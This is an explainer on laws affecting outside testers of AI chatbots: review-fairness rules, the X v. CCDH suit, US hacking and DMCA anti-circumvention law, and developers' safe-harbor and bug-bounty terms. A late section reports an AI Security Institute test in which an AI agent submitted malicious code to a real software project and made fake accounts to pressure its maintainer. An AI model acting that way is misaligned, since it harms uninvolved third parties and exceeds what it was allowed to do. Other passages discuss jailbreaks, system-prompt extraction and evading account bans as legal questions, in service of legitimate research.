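The Delaware judge also cited the U.S. *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* as evidence that the public has an interest in product tests. The act had become law two months earlier, but its ban on review restrictions did not apply to any contract until March 2017. It would have been little use to NSS Labs anyway, because it protects individuals and NSS Labs was a company.

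The Act applies to a "form contract," in which a business sells or leases goods or services on standardized terms that the individual has no meaningful chance to negotiate. A clause in such a contract is void from the start if it restricts the individual's "covered communication" about the business's goods, services or conduct. A covered communication is a written, oral or pictorial review, a "performance assessment," or a similar analysis. The Act also voids clauses that charge a fee or penalty for a review or make customers hand over the rights to what they write.

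A chatbot test fits the phrase "performance assessment" well, so a researcher who pays for a personal account, accepts the standard terms and publishes a failure rate would very likely be covered. A no-benchmark clause in those terms would then have no effect on the researcher. Coverage is less clear for a free account, because the Act covers contracts used "in the course of selling or leasing." A developer could argue that it sells nothing to a free user, and the researcher could answer that the developer uses the same contract to sell subscriptions.

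| Who made the contract | Would the Act void a ban on publishing? |
|---|---|
| An individual with a paid account on standard terms | Very likely, unless an exception applies |
| An individual with a free account on standard terms | Unclear |
| A nonprofit or company with its own account | Probably not, because it is not an individual |
| An evaluator who negotiated an agreement with the developer | No, because the terms were negotiated |
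| An employee or independent contractor, in the contract for their work | No, because the Act excludes these contracts |

*The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms*, by the law firm ZwillGen, likewise concludes that the Act may cover online terms of service but probably not contracts between businesses. This difference is hard to justify for AI testing, because a hobbyist could publish results that a research institute had agreed by contract to withhold, even if the institute had tested the model more carefully. The institute could ask a staff member to open a personal account, but the developer might then argue that the institute was the real customer.

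An employee of a developer might also have a personal account on standard terms. The Act could protect a review of the chatbot that the employee writes as a customer, but it would not cancel the confidentiality promises in the employment contract.

A contract may still forbid customers to disclose trade secrets, confidential commercial information, or material that would clearly invade someone's privacy. It may also forbid content that is unlawful, or that is clearly false or misleading. Companies keep their right to sue for defamation. Another exception covers computer viruses and other "potentially damaging computer code." A developer's argument that this includes a working jailbreak prompt would look weak, because prompts are usually ordinary language. The exception would be a serious risk for a tester who publishes malware that a chatbot wrote. The tester could leave out the code and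 instead describe the malware and report how often the model produced it.

The larger gap concerns testing, because the Act protects communications about a product but does not address how the reviewer obtained the information. The Delaware judge described the Act as voiding clauses that restrict a customer from "conducting" a performance assessment, which suggests wider protection, but the remark was made in passing and the Act did not decide the case. The statute also defines covered communications by their form, as written, oral or pictorial. It therefore probably does not void a ban on automated queries or jailbreaking, even though such a ban can prevent a customer from running a test whose results they have a right to publish.

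The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Act, and state attorneys general and other state consumer protection officials can also bring cases. Offering a contract with a forbidden clause is itself unlawful, so enforcers can act before a company threatens a reviewer. The Act does not expressly let reviewers sue. If a company sues them, they can point out that the clause is void, and they keep any rights they have under state law.

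### X's suit over scraped posts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, opened a Twitter account in 2019 and accepted terms that prohibited scraping, the automated collection of data from a website. In February 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company and restored many banned accounts, CCDH published a report called *Toxic Twitter*. It estimated that ten of the restored accounts would earn the platform up to $19 million a year in advertising, and disclosed that researchers had collected the accounts' posts with a scraping tool.

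Twitter, by then renamed X, sued in July 2023 for breach of contract and on several other grounds. It claimed at least tens of millions of dollars in damages, saying that advertisers had stopped or postponed spending after reading CCDH's publications. It accused CCDH of picking data selectively to mislead readers, but did not sue for defamation.

The court dismissed the whole suit, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc.*, in March 2024. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," the judge wrote. He looked at the damages X sought on the contract claim rather than the claim's label. X's losses came from advertisers' reactions to the report, and X identified no losses from the scraping itself. Its lawyers had conceded that X could not have claimed those losses if CCDH had scraped the posts and told nobody. The claim therefore arose from speech, and California's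 anti-SLAPP law applied to it.

The contract claim then failed for two main reasons. First, under California contract law, a company can recover only losses that were foreseeable when the parties made the contract. In 2019, CCDH could not have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter, restore the banned accounts and lose advertisers over a report about them. Second, the First Amendment prevents a company from avoiding the requirements of defamation law by using another kind of claim to collect damages for harm to its reputation. The judge relied on an earlier case in which the grocery chain Food Lion tried to recover lost sales from a television network after an undercover report on its food handling.

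An AI evaluator could use the constitutional argument more easily than the foreseeability argument. A safety group that opens an account to test a chatbot can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen the developer losing some customers after a bad result.

The reasoning that protected CCDH would not settle a suit over a no-benchmark clause, though the developer might still lose. CCDH broke its contract, if at all, by scraping, before it published its report. The judge distinguished *Cohen* on the ground that the newspapers there broke their promise by publishing. A no-benchmark clause is closer to *Cohen*, because the tester breaks it by publishing. A developer could add that both sides would expect a breach of such a clause to cause lost sales.

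The ruling also does not protect testers who cause direct losses. In another case the judge discussed, anti-abortion activists had secretly recorded Planned Parenthood staff. The Ninth Circuit let Planned Parenthood recover what it had spent dealing with the infiltration and improving security, because it would probably have spent that money even if nobody had published the videos. By the same reasoning, an evaluator whose test crashed a developer's service could owe the cost of repairing it.

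The judge did not decide whether the scraping ban itself was invalid. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where EFF (2024), a digital rights group, argued in a supporting brief that California law voids contract terms that chill speech on matters of public interest. If the court accepted that argument, organizations would gain much of the protection the 2016 Act gives only to individuals. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that at the hearing in the fall of 2026, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

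### What these rules mean for chatbot terms

Stanford HAI found in 2025 that leading AI companies' terms prohibited outside safety research and that their policies did not permit jailbreaking. Unlike a no-benchmark clause, these restrictions on use can put a tester in breach of contract before there is any result to publish, and the 2016 Act probably leaves them in force. A ban on reverse engineering may have the same effect if the developer reads it broadly enough to cover attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Ordinary questions to a chatbot would be harder to describe as reverse engineering.

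Suppose a researcher with a paid personal account sends 1,000 prompts to a chatbot, some of them jailbreaks, and accurately reports 120 unsafe answers. A business customer reads the report and cancels a contract worth $2 million a year. If the terms forbid jailbreaking, the researcher has broken them. But the developer lost the contract because the customer read the report, so under the reasoning in the X case, the developer could not recover the $2 million without a successful defamation claim. The developer could claim for direct harm, such as the cost of repairing something the test damaged, but 1,000 prompts on a paid account would rarely cause any.

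Now suppose the terms allow jailbreaking but forbid publishing the results. The Act would very likely void that ban for the individual researcher. A nonprofit that ran the same test under its own account probably could not rely on the Act. Publishing would then breach the terms, and the $2 million would become a serious risk. Nonprofits therefore need to check for a publication clause before they accept a developer's terms, and they would benefit from a promise by the developer not to enforce it.

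A developer can close a researcher's account much more easily than it can sue, because it does not have to prove a loss or persuade a judge. It can also act while the test is still running. A user who sues to get an account back may also face legal obstacles. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that in the fall of 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had broken their agreement by canceling the site's Facebook account. The court relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services when they act as publishers of other people's material.

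An AI developer might struggle to use Section 230 in the same way, since a chatbot account is mainly a way to use the developer's own product. But the developer would not need that defense if its terms let it close accounts at its discretion. The 2016 Act might help a researcher whose contract made account closure the penalty for a bad review. It would be much harder to use if the contract gave the developer a general right to end the service, because the researcher would have to show that the review was the real reason for the closure.

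## When does testing break hacking or copyright law?

Prompting a chatbot from a valid account probably doesn't violate either of the two American statutes that security researchers worry about most, even if the developer's terms forbid the test. The risk is greater for a tester who breaks through a login, returns after the developer has barred them, or runs an AI agent that reaches someone else's computer. Violating either statute can have much worse consequences for a tester than breaching a contract.

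### Access to computers and locks on works

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorization or exceeding one's authorized access. A separate provision covers people who damage a computer by sending it a program or command. The Act applies to practically any computer connected to the internet.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) concerns locks on copyrighted works. Congress passed it in 1998 because digital technology let people make and distribute near-perfect copies on a vast scale. Its ban on circumvention has two elements, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024):

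- **A lock that "effectively controls access" to a work.** In ordinary use, a person must have to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in. A password is the standard example.
- **An act of circumvention.** The person must decrypt the work, or avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair the lock, without the owner's authority.

A person can violate section 1201's ban on bypassing digital locks without making an unlawful copy. Because software is a copyrighted work, the ban also affects people who test cars, tractors and pacemakers. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, advises the Copyright Office on exceptions to the ban. NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) lists several purposes these locks serve besides protecting copyright,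 such as helping software vendors resist research that could uncover flaws.

Under section 1201, a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Unlike a company suing over a contract, the copyright owner does not have to prove a financial loss. If each of the 1,000 prompts the researcher sent to a chatbot in the earlier hypothetical counted as an act of circumvention, the developer could ask for between $200,000 and $2.5 million.

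### The order against three MIT students

In August 2008, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were due to speak at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, about weaknesses in the fare cards of Boston's transit system. Two days before the talk, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority sued them. The next day, a federal judge ordered them not to give out information that would help anyone get around the fare system's security.

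The order was based on the hacking statute's damage provision. The transit authority had argued that a conference talk could be a "transmission" of information that harms a computer. Ten days later, a second judge refused to extend the order. He thought the provision probably covered sending code to a computer, not speaking to an audience.

By then the conference was over, and the students never gave their talk. The order also failed to keep the weaknesses secret, because the organizers had already handed out the slides and the transit authority had put the students' confidential report in the public court file. Even a weak legal theory can stop testers from publishing on a fixed date if a judge has to decide over a weekend. NSS Labs faced a similar request in 2017, days before its own conference presentation, but the judge denied it.

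### From *Sandvig* to *Van Buren*

For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service could be a federal crime. This worried researchers who test websites for discrimination, because they often need fake accounts, which most sites forbid. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to post fictitious profiles on employment sites to test whether the sites treated candidates differently by race or gender. Before starting, they sued the government, arguing that the threat of prosecution violated their freedom of speech.

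In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that the hacking statute does not criminalize "mere terms-of-service violations on consumer websites." He then dismissed the case without deciding the researchers' constitutional claim, because under his reading the conduct they feared being prosecuted for was not a crime. The researchers got the interpretation they wanted, but a trial court's ruling does not bind other judges.

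A year later, the Supreme Court decided a related question in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a license plate in a police database for money. The Court held by six votes to three that this did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because a person exceeds authorized access only by getting information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Justice Amy Coney Barrett compared the question to whether a gate is up or down. She warned that the government's broader reading would make criminals of millions of people who break a website's or employer's rules.

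For someone with a working chatbot account, the gate is up, even if the terms forbid the question.

However, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized or whether contracts and policies can do so too. A developer could therefore write in its terms that safety testers may not access the service at all, and argue that this makes their access unauthorized. Courts have a good reason to reject that argument, since any company could otherwise turn its rules on use into rules on access by rewording them. The developer has a stronger argument if it bans a tester and backs the ban with a lawyer's letter, and a tester who then opens a second account runs a real risk under the hacking statute.

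### The Justice Department's definition of good faith

The Justice Department's May 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers took most of its definition of good faith from the copyright exemption discussed below. The definition has three parts:

1. The person accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
2. They work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
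3. They use what they learn primarily to make that class of devices or services, or the people who use them, safer or more secure.

The department added that calling something research does not excuse bad faith, such as finding flaws in devices to extort money from their owners. It also told prosecutors not to charge people merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is close to what Wilson and Mislove had planned.

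The policy does not stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting under their own hacking laws, and a later administration can withdraw it. Its definition is also limited to security flaws, which may not include a chatbot's racist answers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that legal protections and companies' own disclosure policies generally leave out flaws unrelated to security. Testers who study bias therefore depend more on how courts interpret "authorization" than on the policy.

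### An exemption that expires every three years

Section 1201 contains a permanent exception for security testing, but it requires permission from the owner of the computer. The Librarian of Congress can also grant three-year exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the ban on circumvention hinders, or probably will hinder, lawful uses of a particular class of works.

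In October 2015, the U.S. Copyright Office (2015) published a rule that included the first broad exemption for security research. It covered consumer devices, voting machines, cars and implanted medical devices. Researchers had to work in a controlled setting and break no other law, and they had to wait a year before testing anything except voting machines.

The 2018 rule dropped the list of devices and relaxed the requirement of a controlled setting. The 2021 rule dropped the condition that research break no other law. According to NTIA, the Register agreed with the Justice Department that this condition could turn an inadvertent or minor violation of an unrelated law into substantial liability under section 1201. The current rule instead includes a warning that the exemption does not protect researchers from other laws.

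The exemptions still apply only if researchers lawfully acquired the device they are testing or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer system. A person who buys a home alarm meets this condition, but someone who tests an online chatbot uninvited may not. The exemptions also cover only the act of circumvention, while other parts of section 1201 deal with making and supplying tools for it (Federal Register, 2018). NTIA thinks most people need someone else's help to use an exemption, so the restrictions on such help could make the exemptions worthless in practice.

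The exemption also needs a new petition every three years. Blaze and Bellovin asked for the next renewal in 2026 (*Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*), and the Register intends to recommend it. Renewal without changes has become fairly simple, but new exemptions take a lot of work. Weinberg (2026) estimates in *Unbalanced Interests* that dozens of organizations spent thousands of hours in 2023 and 2024 asking permission for activities that were already lawful, including security research.

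### Heart devices and a bet on the share price

The hardest case for the idea of good faith came in August 2016. Muddy Waters, an investment firm, published a report claiming that attackers could interfere with pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. A small security company, MedSec, had found the flaws and taken them to Muddy Waters instead of the manufacturer. Muddy Waters had sold St. Jude's shares short, so it would profit if the price fell, and MedSec would get part of that profit. The shares fell about 5% on the day the report was published.

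St. Jude sued both firms for defamation and false advertising, among other claims. Researchers at the University of Michigan also questioned one of the demonstrations, because the error messages could have had an innocent explanation. But in January 2017 the Food and Drug Administration confirmed that attackers could exploit flaws in the bedside transmitter that communicates with the implants, for example to drain an implant's battery. The agency knew of no patient who had been harmed, and the manufacturer released a fix.

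MedSec could not have relied on the copyright exemption for any digital locks it bypassed, because the one-year wait for medical devices had not ended. The Justice Department's policy came six years later, but its definition is still useful for analyzing the case.

A profit motive alone should not disqualify a tester. Companies pay bug bounties, and the judge in the Suzuki case saw no malice in a magazine's need for money. MedSec's conduct was also not extortion, because it did not offer to stay silent if St. Jude paid. MedSec argued that St. Jude had a poor security record and would have ignored a private warning, and it withheld the technical details an attacker would need.

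The order of events is harder to defend. Patients and doctors learned of the danger before the manufacturer could prepare a fix, and the investors gained most if the news was alarming. That is hard to reconcile with work "designed to avoid any harm," even though the main finding was right. A tester with a stake in the share price would do better to tell the manufacturer first, allow a reasonable time for a fix and disclose the stake in the report. The same would apply to an evaluator who bets against a publicly traded AI developer. If the profit depends on surprising the developer, a prosecutor could reasonably doubt that the purpose was solely to test for flaws.

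### What AI researchers asked for in 2024

In the rulemaking that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Supporters of the petition included the bug bounty company HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council, and academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford. They asked for a broader exemption covering "AI trustworthiness research," meaning good-faith testing for bias, discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. They argued that the existing exemption might not cover problems unrelated to security.

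They named three kinds of lock that researchers had to get around:

- **Account requirements**, such as a login that the developer can suspend.
- **Rate limits**, which restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time.
- **Guardrails**, which stop the model from giving harmful answers. A developer can train the model to refuse, add hidden instructions to each prompt, or use a separate program to filter prompts and answers.

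Groups representing film studios, record companies, game publishers and app developers opposed the petition, as did the organizations that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They objected that the proposal could cover almost any computer. They also argued that contracts were the real obstacle to the research and that the Copyright Office has no power to change contracts.

### Why NTIA supported them

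NTIA backed an exemption modeled on the one for security research. It cited a letter from the Justice Department's computer crime section that compared red teaming of AI models to the security research that protects computer networks. The agency also concluded that the testing was fair use, because researchers use the software for a new purpose and the code is mostly functional. NTIA noted that copyright law does not protect developers from the harm to their reputation that might follow if a test exposes flaws.

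NTIA answered the objection about contracts by arguing that a tester can face two threats at once. Breaking the terms of service may carry a much lower penalty than violating section 1201, so section 1201 can deter testers who would have accepted the risk of breaking the terms. NTIA relied on statements from academics and on an open letter signed by more than 350 researchers.

NTIA's proposed text went further than the Hacking Policy Council's by removing the requirement that researchers use a lawfully acquired device or have the operator's permission, because most of the testing in question happens on a developer's system without permission.

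But NTIA agreed with the opponents that breaking terms of service, opening a new account after a ban or getting around a rate limit does not count as circumvention. It warned that treating these acts as circumvention could turn ordinary disputes between websites and their users into criminal matters. It asked the Copyright Office to say explicitly that they are not, if it agreed.

### Why the Register refused

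Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, called the research socially important and probably lawful under copyright law, but recommended against the exemption. The Librarian of Congress followed her recommendation.

First, an exemption would not stop AI companies from obstructing testers. The companies run their models on their own computers, where they could suspend accounts, change a model in the middle of a test or withhold information about it even if section 1201 did not exist. In one example that supporters of an exemption offered, a team cut back its jailbreak tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. In another, Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was studying whether it reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and finished the project.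 The U.S. Copyright Office found no sign in either case that section 1201 had stopped anyone.

Supporters also pointed to a court filing in which OpenAI described the *New York Times*'s testing of its model as hacking. Perlmutter did not see a clear link between that remark and section 1201. NTIA gave more weight to what researchers said they feared, while Perlmutter wanted an example of a project that someone dropped because of the ban.

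Second, the testing probably was not circumvention in the first place. Perlmutter went through the three supposed locks in turn:

- **Accounts.** A login does control access, and hacking through one could violate section 1201. But most trial courts have held that entering a valid password is not circumvention, even if the user was not supposed to have it. A researcher who opens a new account gets in with valid credentials.
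- **Rate limits.** These require users to slow down, not to supply a key. One of the methods that researchers described was waiting longer between requests, which OpenAI's own documentation recommends. Another was to switch between internet addresses, and she doubted that this was circumvention either.
- **Guardrails.** An almost unlimited variety of prompts can pass them, so no special information stands between the user and the model. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even without an attack. A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a guardrail, but the system processes it like any other prompt.

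She was also unsure which copyrighted work the tester was supposedly accessing. Nobody has settled whether copyright protects an AI model, and a chatbot user may never reach the model directly.

Perlmutter worried that an exemption could do harm, because people might infer that any testing outside it was illegal. She would also have had "significant reservations" about NTIA's version. Earlier exemptions dealt with things people had bought or could lawfully use, whereas this one would have applied to other companies' servers. Running many AI queries costs the company money, and she thought abuse could affect its ability to offer free or cheap services.

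The Copyright Office's general counsel called its disagreement with NTIA familiar. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she said that NTIA tends to look at policy, while the office asks what section 1201 authorizes it to do.

### Why the refusal helped testers

Researchers did not get the exemption, but a government office concluded in a detailed opinion that they mostly did not need it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which hosts the Hacking Policy Council, called this a partial win. Cohen wrote for HackerOne, in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, that the decision had reduced the legal risk. Both organizations had campaigned for the exemption and had reason to present the result favorably, but the text of the decision supports their accounts.

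| What the tester does | Copyright Office: circumvention? | NTIA: circumvention? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a valid account for research that the terms forbid | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Spreads out requests to avoid a rate limit | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Uses a prompt to get a harmful answer | Unlikely | Possibly, if the safeguard protects access to a work |
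| Uses a prompt to extract the system prompt | Unlikely | Yes, if a safeguard protects it |
| Breaks into an account by hacking the login | Possibly | Possibly |

The two agencies disagreed about system prompts, the hidden instructions an operator writes to guide a model. NTIA reasoned that copyright could protect these instructions as a written work. If the operator added a safeguard to keep the model from revealing them, a prompt that gets around it would be circumvention.

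The best argument that a prompt can violate section 1201 involves prompts that get a model to reveal its instructions, because those instructions are at least an identifiable work behind a barrier. The argument still has a weakness, because the statute describes a lock that people open with the owner's authority, and ordinary users have no authorized way to reach the instructions. A cautious tester could report that the model revealed its instructions and quote only the lines that matter.

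The opinion is also limited because courts do not have to follow it and the U.S. Copyright Office based its conclusions on a thin record about chatbots that companies run online. The Office added that it did not approve of opening accounts in breach of the terms. A technique that does not violate section 1201 can still break another law. For example, opening a second account after a ban may break the hacking statute.

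As a fallback, NTIA had suggested reading the existing security exemption to cover some of this research, on the theory that a biased or harmful output can itself be a security flaw. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had formally asked for that change. She also noted that most of these tests would probably fail the exemption's requirement of a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission.

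### The next rulemaking

Perlmutter invited AI researchers to apply again if they could show that section 1201 was hindering them. Petitions for the next round were due on August 24, 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes on October 28, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The office's overview of the proceeding names only one class, which concerns repair, so it does not show whether AI researchers have a new petition under review.

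The first comments are due on December 7, 2026, and the last in March 2027. The office plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition and now has to go through the full process. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. This three-year cycle suits products that change slowly, such as pacemakers, better than it suits chatbots, and NTIA doubts that it can keep up with fast-moving technology.

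A new petition would have a better chance if it concerned AI software on a device the researcher owns. For example, a researcher might decrypt a small AI model inside a toy to test how it talks to children. This is much closer to the statute's definition of circumvention, and suspending an account would not stop the test. In 2024 the supporters offered no evidence about such products.

### When an AI agent acts on a stranger's system

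The rules so far concern a person who tests a developer's product. An AI agent can also act on its own during a test, and some of its actions may affect people with no connection to the developer or the tester.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. According to the institute's October 2026 account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

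A developer can permit an evaluator to attack its model and can switch off safeguards for the test, but it cannot give permission on behalf of the maintainer of an unrelated project. The developer and the evaluator can agree on which of them pays if something goes wrong, but the maintainer is not a party to that agreement and can sue either one.

Whether such an incident is a crime depends mostly on what the people running the test knew and intended, but also on the form of the attack. The American hacking statute punishes intentional access without authorization and, in its most serious damage provision, intentional damage. Evaluators who reasonably believed their agent was confined to a simulation would have a strong defense. Submitting code to an open software project may not involve unauthorized access, since many projects let anyone propose a change. If the code ran on somebody's computer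 and damaged it, the case against the person responsible would be stronger.

Evaluators have a weaker excuse of ignorance now that an incident has been published. One who gives an agent open internet access and a hacking task can foresee that it may attack a real target. A court hearing a negligence claim could ask why the evaluator did not use an isolated network. The evaluator would also find it harder to rely on the Justice Department's policy, because a test with no barrier between the agent and the public internet does not look designed to avoid harm.

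Evaluators need technical limits on the agent because instructions alone are not an adequate barrier. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Technical limits include copies of the target systems on a closed network, a list of the only addresses the agent can reach, and a person who approves anything that leaves the network. Evaluators also need a way to notice a breach quickly and warn the people affected.

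### Reform in Britain

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to gain access to a computer while knowing that the access is unauthorized, even without damage or a dishonest purpose. The Act has no defense for good-faith research, so a researcher who finds a flaw in a stranger's system and reports it can be guilty even if the owner is grateful. Prosecutors can decide that a case is not in the public interest, but the researcher then depends on their judgment.

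The UK government began reviewing the Computer Misuse Act in 2021, after years of complaints from the security industry. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, if they meet certain safeguards. Such a defense would give researchers stronger protection than the American charging policy because it would bind the courts. But if Parliament limits it to security vulnerabilities, it may not protect someone who accesses an AI system without permission in order to test it for bias.

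## What safe harbors exist for testing AI systems?

Several AI developers promise not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith, but most of these promises leave out tests of how a model behaves. A tester who gets a chatbot to give racist answers or dangerous medical advice can usually report the problem, but often has no assurance that the developer will accept the test. An EU code of practice offers the broadest protection, against both lawsuits and account suspensions, but it may not help uninvited testers.

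### The 2024 proposal

In a March 2024 paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors asked AI developers to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would not sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend a researcher's account for that work. Both would cover research into any flaw in a system, including every kind of output the developer's usage policy forbids.

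Under the legal commitment, the developer would promise not to sue, treat the testing as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waive any terms of service that prohibited it. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research had been in good faith.

The technical commitment was weaker, because it required only "all reasonable efforts" to avoid penalizing researchers' accounts. A developer could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company. It would also have to offer suspended researchers an appeal and reinstate those who had acted in good faith.

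In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid disrupting the service or violating anyone's privacy. Researchers who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it immediately and delete their copies.

At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and his co-authors thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was ending this practice. The developer would be judging someone who might have just embarrassed it, and a researcher who cannot predict that judgment gets little reassurance from a promise of safe harbor.

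The proposal also compared the policies of seven developers. OpenAI came closest to a full legal safe harbor. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its promise to cover "academic model safety research," although the scope remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research. Cohere allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise, and Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbor. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a process for appealing a penalty.

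Longpre and his co-authors knew of account suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot check those cases or work out how common suspensions were. The best-documented case is that of co-author Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly banned. The proposal notes that suspensions without refunds could quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and that bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

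An open letter asking companies for both protections appeared with the proposal, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, published a summary. NTIA later cited the letter in the copyright rulemaking. OpenAI's policy change shows that a developer can respond to such pressure, but the other companies' current terms suggest that the pressure had limited effect.

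### What developers promise now

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all invite outsiders to report flaws, but on different terms. OpenAI (2026) launched a bug bounty for safety problems in March, and Anthropic issued new bounty terms in May. xAI, the maker of Grok, now uses the name SpaceXSI in its policies. SpaceXSI's (2026) acceptable use policy, which took effect in August, is the strictest of the three.

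| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which flaws does the public bounty cover? | Security flaws and some safety risks, mainly from AI agents | Security flaws in infrastructure and code | Security flaws in products |
| Does it cover jailbreaks? | Only in private campaigns | No | No |
| Who may test? | Researchers who apply | Anyone with a HackerOne address who is not under US sanctions | Bounty participants; only an official red team or people with written consent may get around safeguards |
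| May testers publish? | The announcement sets no rule | Yes, after written confirmation from Anthropic | The security notice sets no rule |
| Does the company promise not to sue? | Not in the announcement | Yes, for research that follows its policy | Not in the security notice |
| Who judges good faith? | The announcement does not specify | Anthropic | The security notice does not specify |
| Does the promise cover suspension? | No promise in the announcement | No | No; jailbreaking can lead to suspension |

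OpenAI's program covers the widest range of behavior. For example, it accepts reports of agents taking harmful actions if the tester can show plausible and material harm. It also covers attacks in which text planted by an outsider takes over a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that works one time in five would not qualify, although it could do great harm in a product with millions of users.

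OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public program but sometimes runs private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk, which researchers must apply to join. It also has a network of vetted red teamers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. These programs are a poor fit for a researcher who wants to study biased answers. OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws case by case, but only if the flaws lead directly to user harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them.

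SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the safety program pays up to $7,500 and follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with some additions. OpenAI's security page refers testers to those rules and contains no legal promise of its own. The company's 2024 promise on academic safety research may still apply, but neither the page nor the announcement repeats it.

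Anthropic explicitly promises not to sue over research done "in accordance with this Policy," but its bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to report such problems by email, but a tester who emails a jailbreak probably cannot rely on the promise. For biased or harmful answers, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists another email address and a thumbs-down button. A separate disclosure program, which Anthropic closed in May 2026 in favor of the bounty (Anthropic, 2026), excluded red teaming and adversarial testing of models.

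Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher made a good-faith effort, though it generally presumes good faith in people who follow its guidelines. It supports researchers' right to publish, but they must first wait for its written confirmation. The terms set no deadline for that confirmation, so a slow reply could delay an accurate report indefinitely.

xAI's terms put testers in an awkward position. A security notice that xAI had online in February 2026 invited people to report jailbreaks by email, yet the August policy bans jailbreaking and adversarial prompting without consent. A tester who reports a jailbreak may therefore be giving the company evidence of a breach. The notice also tells bounty participants that they take part "at your own risk." An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses even barred customers from using tools to benchmark the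 service.

Meta appears to make the strongest promise for security research. According to diostatus (2026), a website that grades companies' disclosure policies, Meta's bounty terms authorize tests of the listed products, rule out civil suits and circumvention claims, and waive conflicting terms of service. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), Meta's bounties covered only privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data, so these protections would not have helped a tester who found that a model gave dangerous advice.

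The same comparison found that Google accepted several kinds of attack on its models, including model theft, but excluded jailbreaks. In June 2026, diostatus found no promise not to sue in Google's general bounty rules, but had only medium confidence in that reading. Microsoft has offered $4,000 to $30,000 for vulnerabilities in its Copilot assistant under a bounty with a safe harbor policy. Microsoft asks testers to report privately and allow time for a fix before they publish.

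The largest gap in safe harbors for AI testing is protection against account suspension, which some companies outside AI already offer. In a policy quoted by diostatus, Walmart promises not to "suspend or terminate the accounts of" researchers who report security flaws under its rules. The insurer State Farm makes a similar promise about access to its applications.

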